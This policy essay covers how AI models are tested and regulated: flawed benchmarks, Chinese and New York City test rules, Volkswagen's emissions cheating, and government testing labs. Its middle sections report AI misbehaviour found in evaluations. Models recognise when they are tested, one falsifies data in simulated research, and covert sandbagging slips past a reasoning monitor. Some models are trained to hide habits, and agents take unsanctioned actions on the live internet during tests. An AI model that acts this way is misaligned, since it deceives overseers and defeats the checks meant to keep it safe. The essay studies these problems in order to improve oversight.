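Some tests are faulty. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the checks or the descriptions of 59.4 per cent. One check looked for a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other checks required repairs that nobody had asked for.

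These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If the other tasks were sound, a model that had not been trained on material from the tasks would be unlikely to score much above 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. But many models had been trained on such material, because the tasks come from public code that developers use for training. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company thought almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included information about a later version of the software.

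OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these faults can raise a model's score. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the checks were too thin, so an incomplete repair could pass.

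SWE-bench Verified still contained many errors after three experts had reviewed each task before its release. Fixing such errors takes a lot of skilled labour but no scientific breakthrough. The argument for investing in testing is strongest here, because a well-funded firm or public laboratory could write private tasks, check them thoroughly and replace them often.

### Models that recognise a test

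Money alone is less likely to solve the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them and still be unsafe.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, using up to five questions that worked well for that model. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

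Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these scores do not show how often a model thinks unprompted about being in a test, or whether it acts on the thought. Their measure also has elicitation problems. A fixed set of questions made some models look less aware than they were, and about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings of real sessions came from which model had written them.

There is separate evidence that models notice tests without prompting. Apollo Research spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But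 Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because Astra often recognised the test and the testing period was short.

Counts of how often models recognise tests are probably too low when they rely on written reasoning, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's activations suggested unspoken awareness in about 29 per cent of the records from its main behavioural tests. Awareness can also change what a model does. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the activations linked to awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

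One partial remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past sessions, kept each conversation up to a certain point and let Astra produce the next step with simulated tools. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these sessions. An automated monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 when Sol did the same tasks. After OpenAI removed the sessions in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases than Sol. Such tests give better evidence than artificial scenarios, at least for everyday programming. However, they require a large store of private conversations, which the developer has but an outside tester could get only with the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

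A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag covertly on questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI says that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags by choice, but a low score from a model of this kind needs other evidence to support it.

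### Searching for planted flaws

A government could test private verifiers by having them search a model for a planted flaw. Researchers have already tried this kind of test.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind trial by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a secret password, so the team could prove that they were hiding an ability. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. An earlier blind trial, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), inspired the design but had no harmless decoys.

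A second team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. They had good access, including the models' activations and a weaker model they knew to be honest. They first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, but classified only one model correctly. They accused all three harmless decoys of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The probes gave some correct warnings, but the decoys' odd habits also set them off.

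The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they got two out of five right, still slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if nobody can tell whether it was there. That may be enough for a government that wants to know what a model can do, provided the tester is allowed to train it.

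The trial had only one team of investigators and a handful of models, so it cannot give a reliable error rate. The sandbagging was also artificial. A developer who wanted to deceive a tester might produce something similar, but a model that began sandbagging on its own could be easier or harder to catch.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger exercise with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models, as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and taught them not to confess. The investigator examined each model and then made ten guesses about its habit, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write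 many varied texts for the model being tested to continue.

Tools for inspecting models' internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only the models' outputs. One of the internal tools, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes ignored or misunderstood useful evidence that a tool had revealed. A stronger investigator might do better, so these figures are a minimum for what auditing can achieve, just as a model's test score is a minimum for its ability.

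The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it. It gained much less on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. A verifier could therefore pass such a test just because the planted flaws were easy to find.

Both exercises took place without a market for private verifiers. A government institute led the first, and researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and a university took part in the second. Both groups released their models for others to use. But neither produced a method that would justify telling a government that nothing is hidden in a model.

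### Which claims a tester can verify

The table sorts the main claims by what a competent outside tester could establish in late 2026 with good access to the model and the company. Without that access, the tester could establish less about several of them.

| Claim | Can a tester verify it? | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a particular dangerous task | Now | Repeated success in a realistic agent task | The tester must rule out cheating, memorised answers and faulty checks |
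| A particular attack gets past the safeguards | Now | A working attack that others can repeat | A repair may stop this attack and leave similar ones |
| The company ran the tests and followed the procedures it described | Now | Test records, documents and interviews | The procedures may be inadequate |
| The model has reached a certain overall level of ability | Partly | Several tests with the developer's best software | Scores depend on the harness and the scoring rules |
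| The safeguards will resist determined attackers | Partly | Long adversarial testing by skilled people | New attacks may work |
| The model behaves well in everyday use | Partly | Simulations based on real sessions | The model may recognise the test, and rare failures may not appear |
| A weak model lacks a dangerous ability | Partly | Failure by a wide margin, even after extra training on the task | Better methods may bring out more |
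| A highly capable model lacks a dangerous ability | Not yet | Low scores with strong elicitation | No test covers every method, and the model may hide its ability |
| The model has no hidden aims or harmful habits | Not yet | Audits that combine conversation, training and inspection of internals | Investigators miss many planted flaws and can accuse harmless models |
| The model will behave well in a rare, high-stakes situation | Not yet | Good behaviour in simulations | The model may act differently when the situation is real |

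## Tests that governments have written into rules

China and New York City have both written tests of AI systems that outsiders could repeat, although Hadfield and Clark's case for private regulators assumes that governments cannot turn their aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. China has set pass marks for chatbots and similar services, and New York City has prescribed a formula for measuring bias in hiring software. Both tests deal with harms that people already knew how to recognise, such as abusive text and unequal selection rates. Neither government's rules contain a comparable test for the catastrophic risks of frontier models. New York's experience also shows that a clear formula achieves little if officials don't check how companies apply it.

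### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures of 2023 ban generative AI services from producing several kinds of content. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out a procedure for applying that ban. The drafters included state institutes, universities and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes it as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. A company registering a service with the authorities should assess it against the requirements and submit a report.

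The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and criminal content, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The others include leaking trade secrets, defaming people and giving unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider writes three banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
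|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that cover all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5 per cent |

The provider checks the first bank in three ways. People judge one sample of answers, a keyword search checks a second for forbidden terms, and a classification model, which is software trained to sort text into categories, checks a third. The model being tested must reach 90 per cent on each check.

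The third bank is the best part of the design because a model that refused every question would fail it, despite getting a perfect score on the second bank. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age and health, all subjects that a nervous developer might otherwise block.

The Chinese authorities have therefore decided how much risk is acceptable, which property to measure as a proxy for it and how large the sample must be. But the developer writes the questions and can either run the test itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the test itself, the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal assessment must sign the report. The document recommends at least 20 questions on each political and discrimination risk in the refusal bank, but it doesn't specify how difficult they should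 be, so a developer could still write easy ones. Some of its other numbers, including the 2,000 questions, are also only recommendations, and a developer that ignores them can still get a clean overall verdict.

### What a pass shows

A sample of 300 questions with a 95 per cent pass mark allows 15 failures, meaning questions that the model answered when it should have refused. If p is the model's true failure rate, and the questions are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of 0 to 15 failures:

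P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>300−k</sup>, for k = 0 to 15

Here C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model fails. The formula gives these results:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 7 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

The test is good at catching a model that fails 10 per cent of the time. It is much less reliable near the limit, where a model that exactly meets the standard would fail the test 43 per cent of the time. If a model passes with exactly 15 failures, its true failure rate could be as high as 7.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The document also sets no limit on repeat attempts. A model with a true failure rate of 7 per cent would have about a 42 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts,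 so a regulator would need to see every result.

These figures apply only to questions like those in the bank. A determined user will try wording the developer did not think of, and repeated attempts make even a 5 per cent failure rate easy to exploit. Such a rate may be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions for making a weapon. A tester would need about 3,000 questions without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a model fails less than once in 1,000 questions. That is six times the minimum size of the refusal bank.

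The document also requires providers to pay close attention to more serious dangers, including AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and AI used to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. But it does not specify a question bank, sample size or pass mark for any of these abilities.

### What the successor standard changed

In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), based on the TC260 document. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard keeps the same question bank sizes, samples and pass marks, and its main text still requires at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to be free of the listed risks. But the refusal rates of 95 and 5 per cent now appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text simply requires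 the service to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

The new standard also requires each bank to include every medium the service now produces, such as text, images, audio and video, and every language it supports. The minimum totals have not risen to match. Suppose a service works in four media and two languages, and its developer divides a sample of 300 questions evenly among the eight combinations, giving each about 38. A service could answer all 38 correctly and still have a true failure rate of almost 8 per cent for that combination, so good results for Chinese text could hide poor results for English audio.

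Other changes help outside testers. For many of the checks, the appendix gives a method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance. Developers must also check regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

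### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to score, rank or sort job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

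The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor first works out the selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the software selects. The impact ratio is then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men, or 48.0 per cent, and 555 of 1,181 women, or 47.0 per cent. The impact ratio for women is 0.470 ÷ 0.480, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex, because a tool that treats women and Black applicants fairly on average could still disadvantage Black women.

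The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 against white men, the most selected group. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided they explain why and publish the group's numbers. This exemption is statistically sensible, but it can leave small minorities with the least protection.

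For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure has a serious flaw because it ignores how far above the median people score. Suppose that out of 100 men and 100 women, 50 men score 90, 50 women score 60, and everyone else scores 40. The median is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews the top 50 applicants, all of them will be men. In public comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the AI auditing company Holistic AI warned the city about this kind of problem, but the city kept the measure.

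Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. It does not adopt the rule of thumb in US employment law that an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. In another of the department's examples, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although doing so might break other discrimination laws.

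New York's rules specify what to measure and how to calculate it, but not how much risk is acceptable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also omit some past data, such as particular periods, if the employer discloses the omission.

### How the New York law worked in practice

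A few months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law did not cover them, because a manager's judgement counted for more than the software's score. Two employers with the same product could therefore have different legal duties, depending on how they used it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders could not check these decisions, so nobody could calculate a rate of non-compliance.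 The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and these employers may not be typical.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. The published ratios may therefore come from the fairest tools or from the employers with the best results to report. By early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 published reports, which covered 116 audits.

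The city did little to correct this. New York State's comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem when they checked the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent went to the wrong place. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

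The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still writing about gaps in enforcement in August 2026.

This record weakens the case for both government and private testing. Legislators wrote a formula that any statistician can apply, but their agency could not enforce its use. Private auditors appeared once the law created demand for them, but the same agency would have struggled to tell a good auditor from a bad one. The law's biggest defects, which have little to do with AI, are that it lets employers decide whether it covers them, sets no minimum result, and depends mainly on complaints from applicants who may not know that employers used software to assess them.

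### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act prescribes few tests and relies on technical standards to explain what its broad requirements for high-risk systems mean in practice. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. The first standard to reach public comment, also in October 2025, covers how a company manages quality. This fits Hadfield and Clark's complaint that standards bodies write procedures instead of measurements.

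The EU has postponed the duties that these standards support. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Leaving the details out of the Act made it easier to pass a general law, but the EU still needed someone to write them before companies could be confident of complying.

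The EU uses a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, test their models with state-of-the-art methods and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The code doesn't prescribe a benchmark or pass mark. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, can also test models itself.

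A code like this stays current because developers have to change their tests as the science improves. But it lets them largely decide how much risk to accept, so two developers could follow it with different thresholds. An official who wants to challenge a threshold needs enough technical knowledge to argue with the company. China's pass marks require less expertise, because an official can at least count the failures.

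### How Volkswagen passed its tests

A precise test can still fail if the company being tested knows exactly what the test will involve. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. In these tests, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. The software monitored inputs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a test, the car used its full pollution controls. On the road it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

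Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014, in a project for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit. When California's air regulator and the federal agency investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software repair. Further tests showed that the repair had not solved the problem. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

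The legal limit was a reasonable measure of pollution, but the test was weak because its conditions were predictable and easy to tell from normal driving. The EU later added a road test, compulsory for new types of car from September 2017, in which traffic, weather and the driver's behaviour vary. This made cheating harder, though officials still measured the same pollutant.

Hadfield and Clark use emissions cheating as an example of companies outwitting government regulators. Independent researchers found the evidence, but it took regulators, who could keep new cars off the market, to get an explanation. An AI test prescribed by government needs similar checks during ordinary use, especially because a model can learn to recognise a test without any engineer deciding to cheat.

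### How quickly tests wear out

Even an honest test can lose its value as models improve. In July 2025, when the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in the meantime, but the increase is far too large for the corrections to explain. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are fairly easy for people, the best scores rose from 3 per cent in May 2025 to 95 per cent in September 2026.

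Most laws take longer than the Chinese drafts did. The dates for those drafts come from TC260's first draft (2023) and from the entry for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Test or rule | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 per cent, July 2025 | 97.6 per cent, September 2026 | 14 months |
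| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 per cent, May 2025 | 95 per cent, September 2026 | 16 months |
| TC260's requirements | First draft, October 2023 | Release, February 2024 | Under 5 months |
| China's national standard | Draft, May 2024 | In force, November 2025 | 17 months |
| EU code of practice | Drafting begins, September 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | 9 months |
| Local Law 144 | Proposal, early 2020 | In effect, July 2023 | About 3½ years |
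| EU duties for high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | First duties apply, December 2027 | More than 6½ years |

If a city council had put ARC-AGI-2 into a bill in May 2025 and moved at New York's pace, the law would have taken effect in late 2028, about two years after leading models reached nearly perfect scores. TC260 and the drafters of the European code took less time than models took to master the benchmarks, but they were writing detailed guidance under existing laws.

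The comparison applies mainly to tests of ability. The arithmetic behind the impact ratio dates from US federal guidelines of 1978, and it remains as informative as AI improves. A refusal test becomes outdated for different reasons. Users find new ways to ask for forbidden material, and developers train their models on old questions. The authorities can replace the old questions without changing the definition of a refusal or the pass mark.

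Saturation also does less damage when a law uses a test as a trigger. A law might require strict security for any model that scores above 50 per cent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If every leading model passes that mark, the law still covers all of them, but officials will need a harder test to decide which models need even stricter rules. Saturation is more harmful when the law treats a high score as proof of safety, since developers may have learned to do well on that test without making their models safer in other situations.

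### Keeping a test up to date

The most obvious remedy is for the legislature to set the goal and let an agency write and revise the test. New York City did something like this with Local Law 144, which the council passed in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. It published its first proposal in September 2022, held two rounds of public comment and postponed the start date twice. The law took effect about nine months after the first proposal. At that speed, an agency could replace an ability test before it saturated only if it started work on the next version almost immediately.

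Speed also depends on expertise. TC260 drew on company engineers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2025 standard. Company engineers know what a test can measure, but they also help choose the pass marks for their own products. An agency with its own engineers could better resist an easy standard. Without them, it might take company advice it could not evaluate, or keep an old test because nobody on its staff could design a new one.

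Another remedy is to keep the questions secret and change them often, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. China's monthly renewal is useful, but the developer writes the new questions, so they aren't secret from the company being tested. An agency could write a separate question bank and use it to check a few developers each month. It would have to run the test in a secure environment, because a developer that processes the questions on its own computers can record them.

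Mistakes in a test are harder to find when the test is secret. OpenAI audited its coding benchmarks and found that even tests that experts have checked can contain many faulty questions. If the result of a secret test can stop a company from selling a product, the company needs a way to challenge that result. An agency could let an independent expert, bound to confidentiality, examine disputed questions, and it could publish old questions once it stops using them. The procedure, scoring rules and sample size can be public from the start.

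New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. If one model scores 96 per cent in March and another scores 93 per cent in April, the difference may come from the questions rather than the models. The agency can account for this by keeping some questions in both versions, or by testing the same older model on each. If the older model drops from 95 to 92 per cent, the April questions are probably harder. These checks require money and staff every month after the legislature has passed the law.

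A third option is to give tests an expiry date. Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, but the audit formula has no end date, so the city can keep using a flawed measure indefinitely. A law could make an ability test expire after 12 months unless the agency confirms that it still works. It could also require a review whenever several leading models score above, say, 90 per cent, because models don't improve on a fixed schedule.

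If a test expires before its replacement is ready, it leaves a gap, and Europe's delayed standards show that this is a realistic danger. The law should therefore cover that gap. For a test of a dangerous ability, a cautious rule would keep the existing safeguards in place until the new test is ready. If the duty expired with the test, developers would have a reason to delay the agency's work.

### Which tests belong in law

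A legislature can reasonably write a test into law when it measures something close to the harm. A selection rate is direct evidence of how software treats applicants, and the share of forbidden questions a chatbot answers is direct evidence of one kind of failure. A score on a mathematics or biology test is much weaker evidence of what someone could do with the model in the real world, so a law that relies on it needs to be easier to change.

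The law must also make the test hard to avoid or cheat. China's third question bank does this by removing the reward for refusing every question. New York's law would be stronger if employers had to report all their hiring software to the city, which could then decide which tools need an audit. Both laws would be stronger if developers and employers had to report every attempt at the test. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, it would be careless to rely only on a scheduled test in artificial conditions.

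The sample size should depend on how much risk the government is willing to accept. Three hundred questions are enough to detect a chatbot that frequently produces forbidden content, but far too few to test for a failure that could kill thousands of people, even if somebody knew which questions to ask.

By these standards, governments can prescribe tests for many common harms, including biased hiring software and chatbots that produce abusive content. They cannot yet set a pass mark that would show a frontier model is safe from catastrophic misuse, because nobody has a test that could support one. A legislature can still require developers to have their models tested, give testers access to the models and set the consequences of a dangerous result. It should leave the test questions and methods to an organisation expert enough to replace them within months and independent enough to resist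 developers who want an easier test.

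## Tests built and run by government laboratories

A government laboratory could be that organisation. It could write a test, try it on new models and replace it within weeks, provided the law left those details to its staff. UK AISI has already built some of the technology for overseeing AI, and testers outside government use it, although Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector will build such technology. The American record is weaker. CAISI has a small budget and no authorisation from Congress, and it can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. Public laboratories can evidently do this work, but governments don't always give them the money or the legal powers.

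### What UK AISI has built

UK AISI publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A tester supplies the tasks, the model's tools and instructions, and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect runs the model on each task and keeps a log. METR and Epoch AI both use it. Because the code is open source, anyone can check how it works, and a tester can repeat somebody else's evaluation without writing new software.

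Inspect handles the easier part of testing. Testers still have to decide what to measure and write tasks that measure it. Because Inspect is free public software, firms in the market that Hadfield and Clark hope for can't expect to earn much by selling a basic alternative. But new verifiers can use it to start work sooner and spend their money on better tests.

UK AISI has also built difficult tests of its own. In one, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round.

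Finishing such a long attack takes great reliability. If a model gets one try at each of the 32 steps and has the same chance of success, p, every time, its chance of finishing is p<sup>32</sup>. A model with a p of 90 per cent will finish only about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 96.3 per cent it will finish 30 per cent, and at 98.4 per cent it will finish 60 per cent. In real attacks, a model can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others, but a modest improvement in reliability can still turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. A laboratory that records how far each attempt gets is more likely to anticipate this change.

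The first three successes were enough to show that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate between 7 and 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with a rate between 26 and 88 per cent. If a model had a constant success rate of 45 per cent, two rounds of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. A government that wanted to track changes in this ability would have to pay for many more runs.

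UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the simulation. A developer would struggle to make that kind of comparison, because it can't normally test a competitor's model before release.

Government test environments can also be insecure. In July 2026, agents in UK AISI's own test runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. News emerged the same summer that developers' models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A law that compels developers to hand over unreleased models should therefore also require the government laboratory to contain them and report its failures.

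### CAISI's money and access

CAISI relies on developers to submit their models voluntarily. It has compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, so unless those developers cooperate, CAISI knows the least about the most important models.

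CAISI has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too small for reliable and systematic testing. For comparison, the ATOMIC Act, a House bill on nuclear risks, would cover only companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years (KDXU, *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*). That minimum averages $400 million a year, about 27 times CAISI's budget.

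This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a tester only has to run a finished model, which costs much less than training one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) argues that a shortage of expert staff would limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power. Secure facilities for classified work would also be expensive.

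Developers also have better access, because their engineers can work with a model throughout its training, change it and test it again. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the government is setting up a scheme in which developers may give it access to a model for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. Thirty days is enough for a useful test, but any developer can decline. The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

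CAISI's future also depends on who runs the executive branch. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told Congress that CAISI should concentrate on standards. A later administration could change its work again, because Congress has never formally authorised it.

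Members of both parties have tried to make CAISI permanent. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would do so and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A Senate bill from February would also make it permanent and expand the government's authority to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The sponsors of the House draft split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

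### Europe's legal right to test

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to insist on testing a general-purpose AI model under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office may evaluate a model if it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

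A developer that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Act does not make developers wait for a test before they release a general-purpose model. This avoids a queue of models awaiting approval, but the AI Office may discover a danger only after people have started using the model. The AI Office has a legal right to test models, but it needs technical staff to do so as much as CAISI does.

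### Three plans for compulsory review

In the United States, two bills and a think-tank proposal would require developers to let outsiders review their most capable models. They differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| Plan | Tester | Effect of a bad result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Department of Energy | The developer gets a report and may still release the model | In the Senate since September 2025; not passed |
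| Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler | National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release | In House committees since November 2026 |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | The developer may not release the model | Published August 2026; a proposal, not a bill |

The Hawley-Blumenthal plan, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would cover any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, with attacks at least as good as those the department expects in the real world. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. This access is much deeper than CAISI can demand now, and it would let the department retrain a model to bring out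 abilities that ordinary testing might miss.

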